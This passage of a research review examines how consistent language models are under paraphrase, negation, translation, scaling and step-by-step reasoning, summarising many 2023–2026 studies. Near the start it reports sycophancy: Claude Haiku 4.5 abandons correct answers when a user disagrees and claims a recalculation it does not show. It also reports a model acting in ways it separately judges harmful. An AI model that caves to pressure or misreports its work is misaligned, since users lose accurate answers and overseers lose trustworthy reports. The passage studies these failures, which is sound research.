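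Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way. The opposing opinion raised its flip rate by 68 to 75 points, and it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one case, it reached the correct answer after working through 54 rounds. When the user disagreed, it announced a recalculation but showed none, and gave the opposite answer with a new, wrong value. Haiku contradicted itself within one conversation, whereas Sonnet 4.6 withdrew errors for a reason. Nine of the eleven models in the study ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so the results don't show how they would behave with more reasoning.

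A model might also change its answer to agree with a user because its first answer was a guess. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reduces this problem by keeping only multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the options were swapped. Wrong opinions from the user still changed some of these answers, and several rounds of opinions changed more answers than one round did in all three models tested.

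The wording of the final question also affects the answers. A consistent model should say "yes" to exactly one of "Was the action wrong?" and "Was the action acceptable?" Under pressure, the models Huang and Zhang tested tended to shift towards "no" on both. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the combined rate of "yes" answers fell by as much as 26 points. A test that asks only one of the two questions would count part of this shift towards the word "no" as a change of verdict.

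### The same question in several languages

The right answer to a factual question seldom depends on the language it is asked in, so a model that gives different dates in English and Japanese has contradicted itself. Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, tested 11 open models with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters. They had other models write several versions of 1,000 factual questions in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the answers were, on a scale where 100 means identical.

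Eight of the 11 models scored lower across all six languages together than within any single language. The largest Qwen3 model, for example, scored between 51 and 55 within each language but 46 across all of them. Some of the difference may come from the measure, since the same answer in two languages may not produce identical numbers. The scores also don't represent the share of matching answers.

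Within a family, agreement across the languages generally rose with model size, from 42 to 47 in Phi-4, from 45 to 52 in Apertus and from 41 to 50 in GPT-OSS. In Qwen3 it rose from 43 to 49 between 4 and 80 billion parameters, then dropped to 46 at 235 billion. Family mattered about as much as size, and Apertus with 8 billion parameters scored nearly as high as Qwen3 with 235 billion. Across all the models, the correlation between size and agreement was 0.42, which could easily be due to chance with only 11 models.

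In single-language tests, Qwen3 4B scored 47 in Italian and 57 in Vietnamese. Campese and Lauriola suggest that Vietnamese is easier because its words don't change form for tense or number, but they note that other models didn't do better in Vietnamese.

Accuracy gives a firmer estimate of how often the answers conflict, because two sets of answers must differ at least as often as the gap between their accuracies. Qwen3 235B got 47.0% of the questions right in English and 32.9% in Japanese, so it was right in English but not in Japanese on at least 14% of them. The gap between its best and worst languages was 14 points, against 9 for Qwen3 4B, while the gap for Apertus was between 4 and 5 points at both sizes. Qwen3 235B was more accurate than Qwen3 4B overall (41.3% against 31.6%) but slightly less accurate in Chinese and Japanese. Higher overall accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee closer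 agreement between languages.

Refusals or faulty translations may explain some of the gap. The researchers checked samples by hand only in English and Italian, and found that about 95% of the versions were equivalent.

### Stated judgment and conduct

A model's actions can also conflict with what it says. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a model often engaged in conduct it judged harmful when asked about it separately. This conflict is between judgment and conduct rather than between two statements, so a test that only compares answers would miss it.

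## Comparisons of smaller and larger models of the same family

Comparing models of different sizes from the same family gives the clearest evidence of how scale affects consistency, because the developer trains them in similar ways. If consistency rises steadily from the smallest model to the largest, size is the most likely cause.

Even within a family, models rarely differ only in size. Among the larger models in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), each step up in size also changed the architecture, the numerical precision and the number of active parameters (those used for each token). The word "larger" can therefore be misleading. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than the smaller Qwen3-4B.

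Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, can also make the small model steadier than its size would suggest. Post-training can matter more than size. In the multiple-choice tests by Lunardi and colleagues, the base version of Mistral Nemo averaged 24% accuracy, about what guessing would give, while the version trained to follow instructions averaged 63%. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the steadiness of moral judgments in role-play differed up to 33-fold between models. Model family explained nearly all of this variation, and size explained none.

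### Inverse scaling on negated questions

In early tests of negation, larger models often did worse than smaller ones. This is an example of inverse scaling, in which a measured quality gets worse as models of one family get larger. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) lists several cases. In one, larger models were worse at following a prompt that asked for an incorrect answer.

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) studied how performance on negated questions changes with model size. They used NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions, each with two options. The right option is the one that would be wrong without the negation. For example, the options for "The capital of Azerbaijan is not?" are "baku" and "kidnapped", and the right answer is "kidnapped". Some of the questions are odd, as this one is, but people who checked 50 of them agreed with every answer.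 The researchers tested four model families on 100 questions. To make any trend easier to see, they chose questions that larger models answered better than smaller ones before the negation was added.

The table shows GPT-3's accuracy in percent. The hint was to choose the wrong answer to the original question if there was a negation. The worked examples first answered the original question and then switched to the other option.

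| Prompt | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 54 | 54 | 36 | 33 |
| With a hint | 55 | 47 | 35 | 51 |
| With worked examples | 48 | 48 | 53 | 65 |

Across the same four models, scores fell with size, fell and then recovered, or rose, depending on the prompt. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the small differences could be due to chance. When the prompt contained only the question, three of the four model families showed inverse scaling.

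Zhang and colleagues explain these trends by combining two skills. The first is answering the original question, which improves steadily with size. The second is noticing that the negation matters, which stays at the level of guessing and then improves abruptly. Suppose a model answers a share *q* of the original questions correctly and switches its answer with probability *n* when it sees a negation. It gets a negated question right if it knew the original answer and switched, or if it had the original answer wrong and didn't switch:

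accuracy on negated questions = *q* × *n* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *n*)

When *n* is zero, the score on the negated questions is 1 − *q*, so it falls as the score on the original questions rises. When *n* is one, it is *q*, so the two scores rise together.

The researchers measured the second skill by asking whether sentence pairs such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love" were the same or different. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this test, so they set *n* to twice the accuracy minus one. The next table applies the formula to their measurements of the GPT-3 Text Series, versions of GPT-3 with additional training. All figures are percentages.

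| Model | Original questions | Same or different | Negated, by formula | Negated, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 41 | 63 | 54 | 61 |
| babbage | 47 | 49 | 53 | 53 |
| curie | 51 | 50 | 49 | 48 |
| davinci | 88 | 51 | 14 | 31 |
| davinci-v2 | 94 | 95 | 85 | 56 |
| davinci-v3 | 95 | 99 | 93 | 71 |

The formula predicts the fall and recovery in accuracy but exaggerates both. Zhang and colleagues meant it to explain the direction of the trends, not the exact scores. Accuracy only fell across the first four models, so the recovery comes entirely from the last two, which differ from the others in more than size. OpenAI derived davinci-v2 from a separate model trained on code, and didn't publish the size of either. The table therefore supports the idea of two skills better than the idea that size alone brings the second.

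A smaller experiment in the same paper controlled the training text. The researchers fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2 on film reviews, each followed by a sentence such as "This does suggest it is good", and negated a small share of those sentences. After one pass through the text, performance on negated sentences fell as model size increased when 0.01% of the training sentences contained a negation. It fell and then rose with size at 0.1%, and rose steadily at 1%. After three passes, it fell and then rose at 0.01%, and rose steadily at 0.1%. The number of negations in training could therefore determine whether larger models did better or worse.

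Falling accuracy on negated questions doesn't prove that larger models contradicted themselves more. A model that ignores negation gives the same answer to both versions of a question, so every pair conflicts. If its accuracy on the original questions rises from 50% to 90%, its accuracy on the negated ones falls from 50% to 10%, but it contradicts itself just as often. A small model that guessed afresh each time would also score about 50% on the negated questions, but only about half its pairs would conflict, so a score of 50% can't distinguish guessing from ignoring negation.

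NeQA was also an entry in a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), many model families, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all the Anthropic models, fell below chance on NeQA once training compute passed about 10²² operations. One version of GPT-3 recovered at its largest size, while Google's PaLM improved slightly at its largest size but still scored below its smallest version. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) also reports that models of various sizes, including GPT-3, often failed to account for negation.

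### Negation in later families

Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, found a more favorable result with newer models. They gave each model a premise and a claim, asked whether the claim was true according to the premise, then repeated the question with the claim's main verb negated. They excluded cases that the premise left open, so exactly one claim in each pair was true. One set of premises came from Wikipedia and the other from descriptions of everyday images.

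The table shows the percentage of the time that the models gave opposite answers to the two English claims, which directly measures negation consistency.

| Family | Parameters | Wikipedia facts | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3B / 8B / 70B | 73.5 / 88.6 / 94.8 | 81.2 / 86.9 / 92.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5B / 7B / 72B | 64.8 / 89.5 / 92.7 | 62.4 / 77.4 / 80.9 |
| Mistral | 12B / 22B / 123B | 87.9 / 91.5 / 91.3 | 87.1 / 66.8 / 80.6 |

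Llama and Qwen became more consistent with each increase in size, and most of Qwen's gain came between the smallest and middle sizes. Mistral was an exception on image descriptions, where the smallest of its three models was the most consistent. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between size and consistency was 0.82 on the Wikipedia facts but only 0.27 on the image descriptions.

Qwen's lower scores on image descriptions may have a separate cause. Its models were unusually accurate on the English claims without negation, and Vrabcová and colleagues suspect that the original test was in the models' training data. Memorized answers would raise accuracy on those claims but not on the negated ones, so the answers to more pairs would conflict.

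The results may differ from those of the earlier studies because all nine models were trained to follow instructions, while most of the GPT-3 models tested on NeQA were not. The task also differed, since the premise contained the relevant information, whereas NeQA required the model to recall it. Vrabcová and colleagues didn't examine the effects of post-training, so their results show that newer families handle negation better at larger sizes, but not that size alone is the cause.

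The trend continued in the Gemma 3 family on questions without a premise. Yoon and colleagues measured how often a model changed an originally correct answer when the question was negated, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The rate rose from 39.1% with 4 billion parameters to 47.4% with 12 billion and 62.6% with 27 billion. The improvement was uneven, and on logic questions about an invented world the rate fell from 66.4% to 50.4% before rising to 70.1%. Even the largest model repeated its original answer in more than a third of all cases.

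### Paraphrases and model size

On paraphrased facts, size helped earlier models steadily but slowly. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, used a revised version of ParaRel, the set of fill-in-the-blank statements from 2021. They removed subjects with more than one recorded answer, such as a games console listed under both Sony and Nintendo. Four sizes of Meta's original LLaMA gave these results, in percent:

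| Parameters | Matching pairs of answers | Accuracy on the original wording | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 67 | 67 | 36 |
| 13B | 68 | 70 | 39 |
| 33B | 70 | 75 | 42 |
| 65B | 71 | 75 | 43 |

Each doubling in size added about one percentage point of consistency. Even if that rate continued, raising consistency from 71% to 81% would take ten more doublings, or about 1,000 times as many parameters. The results don't show whether the larger models had stored more facts or could recall the same facts across more wordings of a prompt.

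Looking facts up improved consistency more than increasing model size did. Atlas, a model with 330 million parameters that retrieves passages from Wikipedia, gave matching answers 74% of the time, slightly more often than a LLaMA model about 200 times its size. Without retrieval, its consistency fell to 60%. Its developers hadn't trained it to work without retrieval, which might explain the drop, but T5-base, the model they had started from, was about as consistent, at 59%.

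Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, tested newer model families on multiple-choice questions in three wordings, each with the options in eight different orders. For each question, Choi calculated the standard deviation in accuracy between the wordings. On general knowledge questions, Llama 3.1's average standard deviation was 22 percentage points with 8 billion parameters, 11 with 70 billion and 10 with 405 billion. On mathematics questions, it was 26, 12 and 7 points. These figures are converted from Choi's logarithmic scale.

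Part of the first drop comes from the choice of questions. Choi kept only those on which the 8-billion-parameter Llama had been fully reliable in one or two of the three wordings, so that model was bound to look unstable. The comparison between the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models doesn't have this problem, and it showed a clear gain only in mathematics.

Mistral's larger model was also steadier on both subjects, but Qwen 3's was not. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B varied by 4 points and Qwen3-30B-A3B by 6. Choi suggests that distillation from stronger models helped the smaller one. The larger one also uses fewer parameters for each token than the smaller one, so the result is not clear evidence that larger models are less steady. In the paraphrase tests by Faghih and colleagues, larger Qwen 3 models were generally steadier on average across four benchmarks.

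One study, *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite trend. It rewrote 19 science problems in eight ways and counted a response as stable if its similarity to a reference solution barely changed. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave stable responses 79.6% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The similarity score compares whole texts, so a correct answer with a different explanation can count as unstable. For Hermes 4, the larger model had more stable responses (67.1% against 50.7%), but its scores also changed more on average, so which size is steadier depends on the measure.

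### Why small models can look consistent

Lunardi and colleagues found that accuracy and consistency were negatively correlated among smaller models (−0.51) and positively correlated among larger ones (+0.79). Each data point was one model's result on one benchmark, and the models came from different families, so these correlations do not measure what happens when a developer enlarges a model.

Consistency follows a U shape as accuracy rises. The weakest models are consistent because they seem to give one fixed answer. When a model starts to respond to the question, its answers also start to depend on the wording, so it can become less consistent as it becomes more accurate. The strongest models are consistent because they are usually right. Size alone doesn't determine where a model falls on this curve. Two BLOOM models, with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, had the same accuracy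 on all six benchmarks, about what guessing would give.

The larger models also had better post-training on average. All the open models among them could follow instructions, whereas several of the smaller models seemed unable to do the task, so post-training probably explains some of the difference between the two correlations.

Caspar Oesterheld asked 32 models to rate critiques of arguments and then to rate the same critiques with slightly different wording. A model that always gave the same rating would have looked consistent, so Oesterheld divided the differences in ratings between wordings by how much the model's ratings varied overall. By this measure, better models were only slightly more consistent, with a correlation of 0.38 with one outlier excluded. GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest version of GPT-4.1, was among the most consistent.

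### A decline with size in base models

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger base models did worse on two logical relations. The researchers tested models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "A Golden Retriever is a", and recorded the probabilities of certain next words, such as "dog" and "mammal".

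Several words may fit in the same place, so even a good one can have a low probability. The researchers therefore multiplied the odds of each word by the approximate number of plausible next words. If about 50 words would fit, a word with a raw probability of 1% gets an adjusted probability of about 34%. They treated the adjusted probability as the probability that the model accepts the word.

They then calculate how likely the accepted words are to satisfy a logical rule, treating each acceptance as a separate random event. For the rule "*a* if and only if *b*", which applies to paraphrases, both must hold or neither:

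satisfaction = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

To correct for chance, they compare this with the satisfaction when every probability is 50%:

score = (satisfaction − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance is 0.5 for this rule. The table works out a few cases.

| *a* | *b* | Satisfaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 | 0.04 |

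Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 get four times the score of 0.6 and 0.6, although the second pair agrees exactly. The score combines agreement with confidence. Including confidence is reasonable because a model that accepts each of two paraphrases 60% of the time, independently, makes the same decision on both only 52% of the time. But the score can fall even when a model's probabilities move closer together, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that they agree less.

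For negation, the benchmark requires that exactly one of two statements hold. It doesn't use "if and only if", but this rule raises the same difficulty. Probabilities of 0.6 for a claim and 0.4 for its opposite correctly add up to one but score only 0.04. The decline appears on two other rules. Forward implication requires that if a golden retriever is a dog, it is also a mammal. Transitivity adds the step that every dog is a mammal. The table gives the percentage of examples on which the smallest and largest models in each family beat chance.

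| Family | Forward implication | Transitivity | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 12B | 79.7 → 45.2 | 81.0 → 40.4 | 18.5 → 19.2 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 68.7 → 50.0 | 52.7 → 35.2 | 23.1 → 22.7 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B | 82.8 → 64.1 | 76.4 → 56.4 | 17.2 → 20.9 |

The decline on implication and transitivity remained when the researchers adjusted the probabilities in two other ways. The results for statements that exclude each other varied more with the adjustment. Gemma's score on incompatible categories, such as mammal and reptile, rose with size from 49% to 55% with the main adjustment and from 42% to 72% with one of the others.

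### Fleas and insects

An implication fails only if its first part (*a*) holds and its second (*b*) doesn't, so its satisfaction is 1 − *a*(1 − *b*), and chance is 0.75. A model can therefore pass by giving the first part a low probability. One of the test's sentences uses the cat flea's scientific name and begins "Ctenocephalides Felis is a type of". The smallest Gemma model gave "flea" an adjusted probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, while the largest gave "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03. On the implication from "flea" to "insect", the small model scored 0.94 and the large one −2.21, although the large model was much better at identifying the animal.

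A model could be called inconsistent if it gives "flea" a higher probability than "insect", since every flea is an insect. In Gemma 3, the broader word had the higher probability in 64.7% of examples at the smallest size but only 30.1% at the largest. If these probabilities were beliefs about animals, the largest model's beliefs would be less coherent than the smallest model's.

These probabilities are better understood as predictions about the next word. A writer who knows that an animal is a flea will usually write "flea", and only one word can come next, so a high probability for "flea" leaves little for "insect". The adjustment doesn't remove this competition, because a model that gives "flea" nearly all the probability has few plausible alternatives, so the multiplier is small and "insect" stays improbable. Richardson and colleagues caution that the decline doesn't show that larger models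 are worse at reasoning.

They also tried requiring the model to accept all the true statements in each example, which tests accuracy more than consistency. Scores on forward implication then hardly changed with size for Gemma (39.5% to 40.7%) or Qwen (51.6% to 53.3%). The small models' lead in these families had depended on passing examples without having to know the facts. Llama's score still fell with size, from 60.8% to 43.9%, because its larger models were no more likely to accept the specific word and less likely to accept the broad one. The Llama comparison also mixes releases, with the two smaller models from version 3.2 and the largest from 3.1.

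### One family under two measures

Two studies of negation in Gemma 3 got different results when comparing the models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues found clear improvement in the larger model, while Richardson and colleagues found almost none (18.2% and 19.2%). Yoon and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models complete questions, whereas Richardson and colleagues had base models continue unfinished sentences. Neither study used both tests on the same version of a model, so the difference could come from post-training, the form of the test or both.

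The gains in consistency from size are clearest when researchers compare answers from models trained to follow instructions, especially on paraphrased mathematics and on negated claims with the facts supplied. Size doesn't improve every kind of consistency. Larger versions of GPT-3 were no better at reversing newly taught facts, in a test that used the models' answers and not only next-word scoring. Resistance to user pressure doesn't rise steadily with size either. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters both scored 0% in one test where the user appealed to authority.

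The effect of model size on actual contradictions involving implication and transitivity remains unknown. A direct test would ask models of each size, in separate questions, whether the cat flea is a flea and whether it is an insect, then count how often they say yes to the first and no to the second.

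## Comparisons with and without step-by-step reasoning

Many recent models can answer with reasoning mode on or off. Comparing the two settings avoids most of the problems of comparing model sizes, because the parameters stay the same and only the text before the answer differs.

Suppose a model was trained on an actor's biography that names his mother as Edith Marlow, and someone asks it who Edith Marlow's son is. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model has to produce the actor's name immediately, going from mother to son, which it may never have been trained to do. With reasoning, it can list actors who might fit, recall each one's mother and keep the one that matches, so it only has to go from son to mother. It could also rewrite a double negation as a plain statement before answering, or check an answer by working the problem again.

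Step-by-step reasoning can make answers vary more. Because of random sampling, two attempts at the same question can start with different candidate answers or recall different facts, and the later steps depend on these. Longer reasoning gives the attempts more chances to diverge, though they will still reach the same answer if the model notices and corrects its mistakes.

The tests described so far gave mixed results. High reasoning effort made GPT-5.4-mini more consistent on CRTBench's logical rewrites but did not change GPT-5.4's overall score. In the Maryland paraphrase tests, reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more consistent in mathematics but mostly not on obscure facts.

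### Stored facts and recalled facts

A model that can't answer a factual question may never have learned the fact, or may have stored it but be unable to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls these failures of encoding and failures of recall. To tell the two apart, the researchers built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

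Two of the ten questions test encoding. One gives the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, stops just before Paterson's name and asks it to continue. The other gives nearly the same text but ends with a question. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either question are right. Reasoning is always off for these two questions because the model might otherwise work out the fact instead of remembering it.

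Four questions test recall without the article. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, whom the article mentions second, and two reverse questions ask for the band. One question in each pair stays close to the article's wording, and the other is more conversational. The model counts as knowing the fact only if more than half of its answers to each of these four questions are right. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

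The researchers tested 13 models with and without reasoning, eight times per question, and collected more than four million answers. The table gives results for seven of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known in at least one mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
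| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.5 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Facts that were encoded but not recalled without reasoning made up 26% of all facts for Gemini and 34% for GPT-5. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25% to 33%.) In models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not recalled, and less than 20% of those that weren't encoded. Reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by letting a model recall facts it has already encoded. The figures in the table's last column are slightly too high, because they include facts that a model knew without reasoning but lost when reasoning was on.

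Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma 3 models that size improves encoding more than recall. The number of facts that were encoded but not recalled grew with size, mostly because the larger models had encoded far more facts. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled without reasoning still rose, from about 6% in the 1B model to 47% in the 27B model.

### What happens to the reversal curse

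Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%, so it passed only the direct pair for about 18%, only the reverse pair for about 9%, and neither for about 8%. Most of its failures were in only one direction, and about a third of those were on the direct questions, which the article's word order should have made easier.

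Reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Reasoning narrowed this gap in 9 of the 13 models. The paper lists five exceptions, the four Gemma 3 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although 9 of 13 leaves only four. Reasoning also narrowed the gap between rare and common facts, but a larger share of that gap remained. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but its recall of encoded facts differed between the two groups by about 21 points without reasoning and 12.5 with it.

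The reverse disadvantage mostly disappeared when the models could choose from four options. In this format, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models have learned the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure to recall it.

A simpler explanation is that once "Love and Money" appears among the options, the model can recall who played bass in that band, which requires only the forward link. The options can also help the model rule out wrong answers. One wrong option here is Friends Again, which the question has already named as the musicians' former band. A model could therefore pick the right answer without having stored any link from Paterson to Love and Money.

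This is still consistent with the training account of reversal, in which learning a fact in one order doesn't strengthen the reverse prediction. GPT-5's correct reverse answers may come from text that stated the facts in the reverse order. In practice, though, GPT-5 failed the reverse questions for about a quarter of encoded facts rather than nearly all of them, and reasoning closed most of the gap with direct questions. Reasoning can do this even if the model still lacks the reverse association, because the model can propose candidate answers and check them in the forward direction.

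The benchmark covers only one-step questions about fairly prominent facts. Calderon and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two wordings in any of 104 statistical tests. This doesn't conflict with the paraphrase studies, because the tests compared only overall success rates.

### Why extra text helps a model remember

Recalling a fact such as a bassist's name requires no chain of logic, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off and 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets. They found two reasons why it helps.

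The first way reasoning helps is by giving the model extra computation. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer after replacing its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other, although the added text contained no information. A single "Let me think." helped less. Repeating it past a certain length made the answers worse, and repetition never matched the full benefit of real reasoning.

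The second is that generating related facts helps the model recall the answer. With reasoning off, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that revealed the answer and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. This recovered most of the improvement from reasoning.

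A model may recall false facts while reasoning step by step. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of attempts reached the correct answer when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. If a model recalls a true fact in one attempt and invents one in the next, the two attempts may reach different answers.

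Gekhman and colleagues mostly measured whether at least one of up to 100 attempts was right. A model can score higher on this measure by varying its answers more, so the result shows that reasoning increases the number of facts a model can recall, but not that it makes the model's answers more consistent.

### Training for reasoning and asking for steps

Calderon and colleagues checked how consistently models answered correctly. For each question, they estimated the probability that a model would be right at least once in eight attempts and the probability that it would be right nearly every time. If reasoning only made the answers more varied, it could raise the first probability but not the second.

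Step-by-step reasoning raised both the chance of at least one correct answer and the chance of reliable correctness in GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and most of the other models trained for reasoning. The researchers also asked models without such training to write out steps. In the three larger Gemma 3 models, this made at least one correct answer more likely but reliable correctness less likely, so asking for steps can make a model less consistent. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, since the models also differ in size, data and other post-training.

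Training for reasoning usually concentrates on mathematics and code, and doesn't automatically teach a model to recall facts well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and other factual questions and found that they didn't reason as well as they could by default. Telling them to think step by step helped, though the same instruction is unnecessary in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions then taught models to recall more.

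### How much of the error is variation

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined what remains when a model fails. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which stays the same across attempts, such as a preference for one wrong option, and variance, which changes between attempts. Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error over all questions. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and approaches 1 if its errors vary from one attempt to the next.

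An invented test of 100 two-option questions shows how the measure behaves. If *q* is the share of attempts at a question that are wrong, then squared error, scaled to equal *q*, splits into a bias part of *q*² and a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). The two models below differ in how many questions they always get right, get right half the time or always get wrong.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
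| Questions always right | 40 | 80 |
| Questions right half the time | 40 | 20 |
| Questions always wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that two attempts disagree | 20% | 10% |

Error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, doubles from 0.25 to 0.50 because the steady errors fall faster than the variance. But the stronger model varies half as much and contradicts itself half as often, so a rise in error-incoherence is not evidence that a model has become less consistent.

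Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen 3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They normally collected at least 30 answers per question. On the multiple-choice benchmarks they also changed the worked examples in the prompt each time, so the variance there reflects context as well as chance. Their main results use a logarithmic version of the formula, and the squared version gave similar trends.

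The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variation. Harder questions could explain this by themselves, since they also lead to longer reasoning. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. That share was substantially higher in the longer half, while accuracy was about the same. Because accuracy was similar, the larger share probably means more variation. This doesn't show that length causes the variation, because a model may write more when it is already unsure.

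Deliberately giving the models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget leaves more room to backtrack and correct errors. Averaging several attempts helped more predictably. With o4-mini on graduate-level science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged. Bias stayed the same, because averaging makes answers more consistent without correcting errors that the model repeats across attempts.

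As the Qwen 3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Both bias and variance generally fell with size. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, as in the invented example, so variance made up a larger share of a smaller total error.

### Objections to the measure

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* first objects that the paper's definition of "incoherence" doesn't match what most people mean by the word. Under that definition, a broken model that gives one answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost entirely incoherent, even though it hardly ever errs.

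The essay also disputes the emphasis on model size. It points out that incoherence in the Gemma 3 family fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest, and it attributes some of the upward trends in Qwen 3 to noise. It says the results could support a link between incoherence and task length. Its last main objection is that these experiments would not justify conclusions about future superintelligent systems, whichever way the trends had gone.

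One of the researchers replied, agreeing with some of the points and saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", which the current paper changes to "error-incoherence". In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the link between error-incoherence and longer tasks their most robust finding.

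The paper also acknowledges that its method needs a definite target, such as a correct option or a set of software tests, so it can't properly measure open-ended goals. Its experiments don't identify the mechanism that makes errors more varied as reasoning gets longer. The measure covers only repeated attempts at one task, so it doesn't test whether a model's answers to different questions contradict each other.

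### Alice's brothers and sisters

Some simple problems expose a different weakness. In one, Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and a model must work out how many sisters each of her brothers has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is a sister too. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) varied only the two numbers, keeping both at 7 or below, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

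GPT-4 was right nearly every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. Asking it to think carefully didn't remove the difference. When the question instead asked for the total number of girls, which has the same answer, both strong and weak models did well on every version. The models could therefore handle the numbers and the addition, and had trouble only with taking the brother's point of view.

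The versions describe different families, so a model that gets one right and another wrong has applied one rule unreliably rather than contradicted itself about a fact. This is still similar to the failures on logical rewrites, because the change shouldn't affect whether a model can solve the problem.

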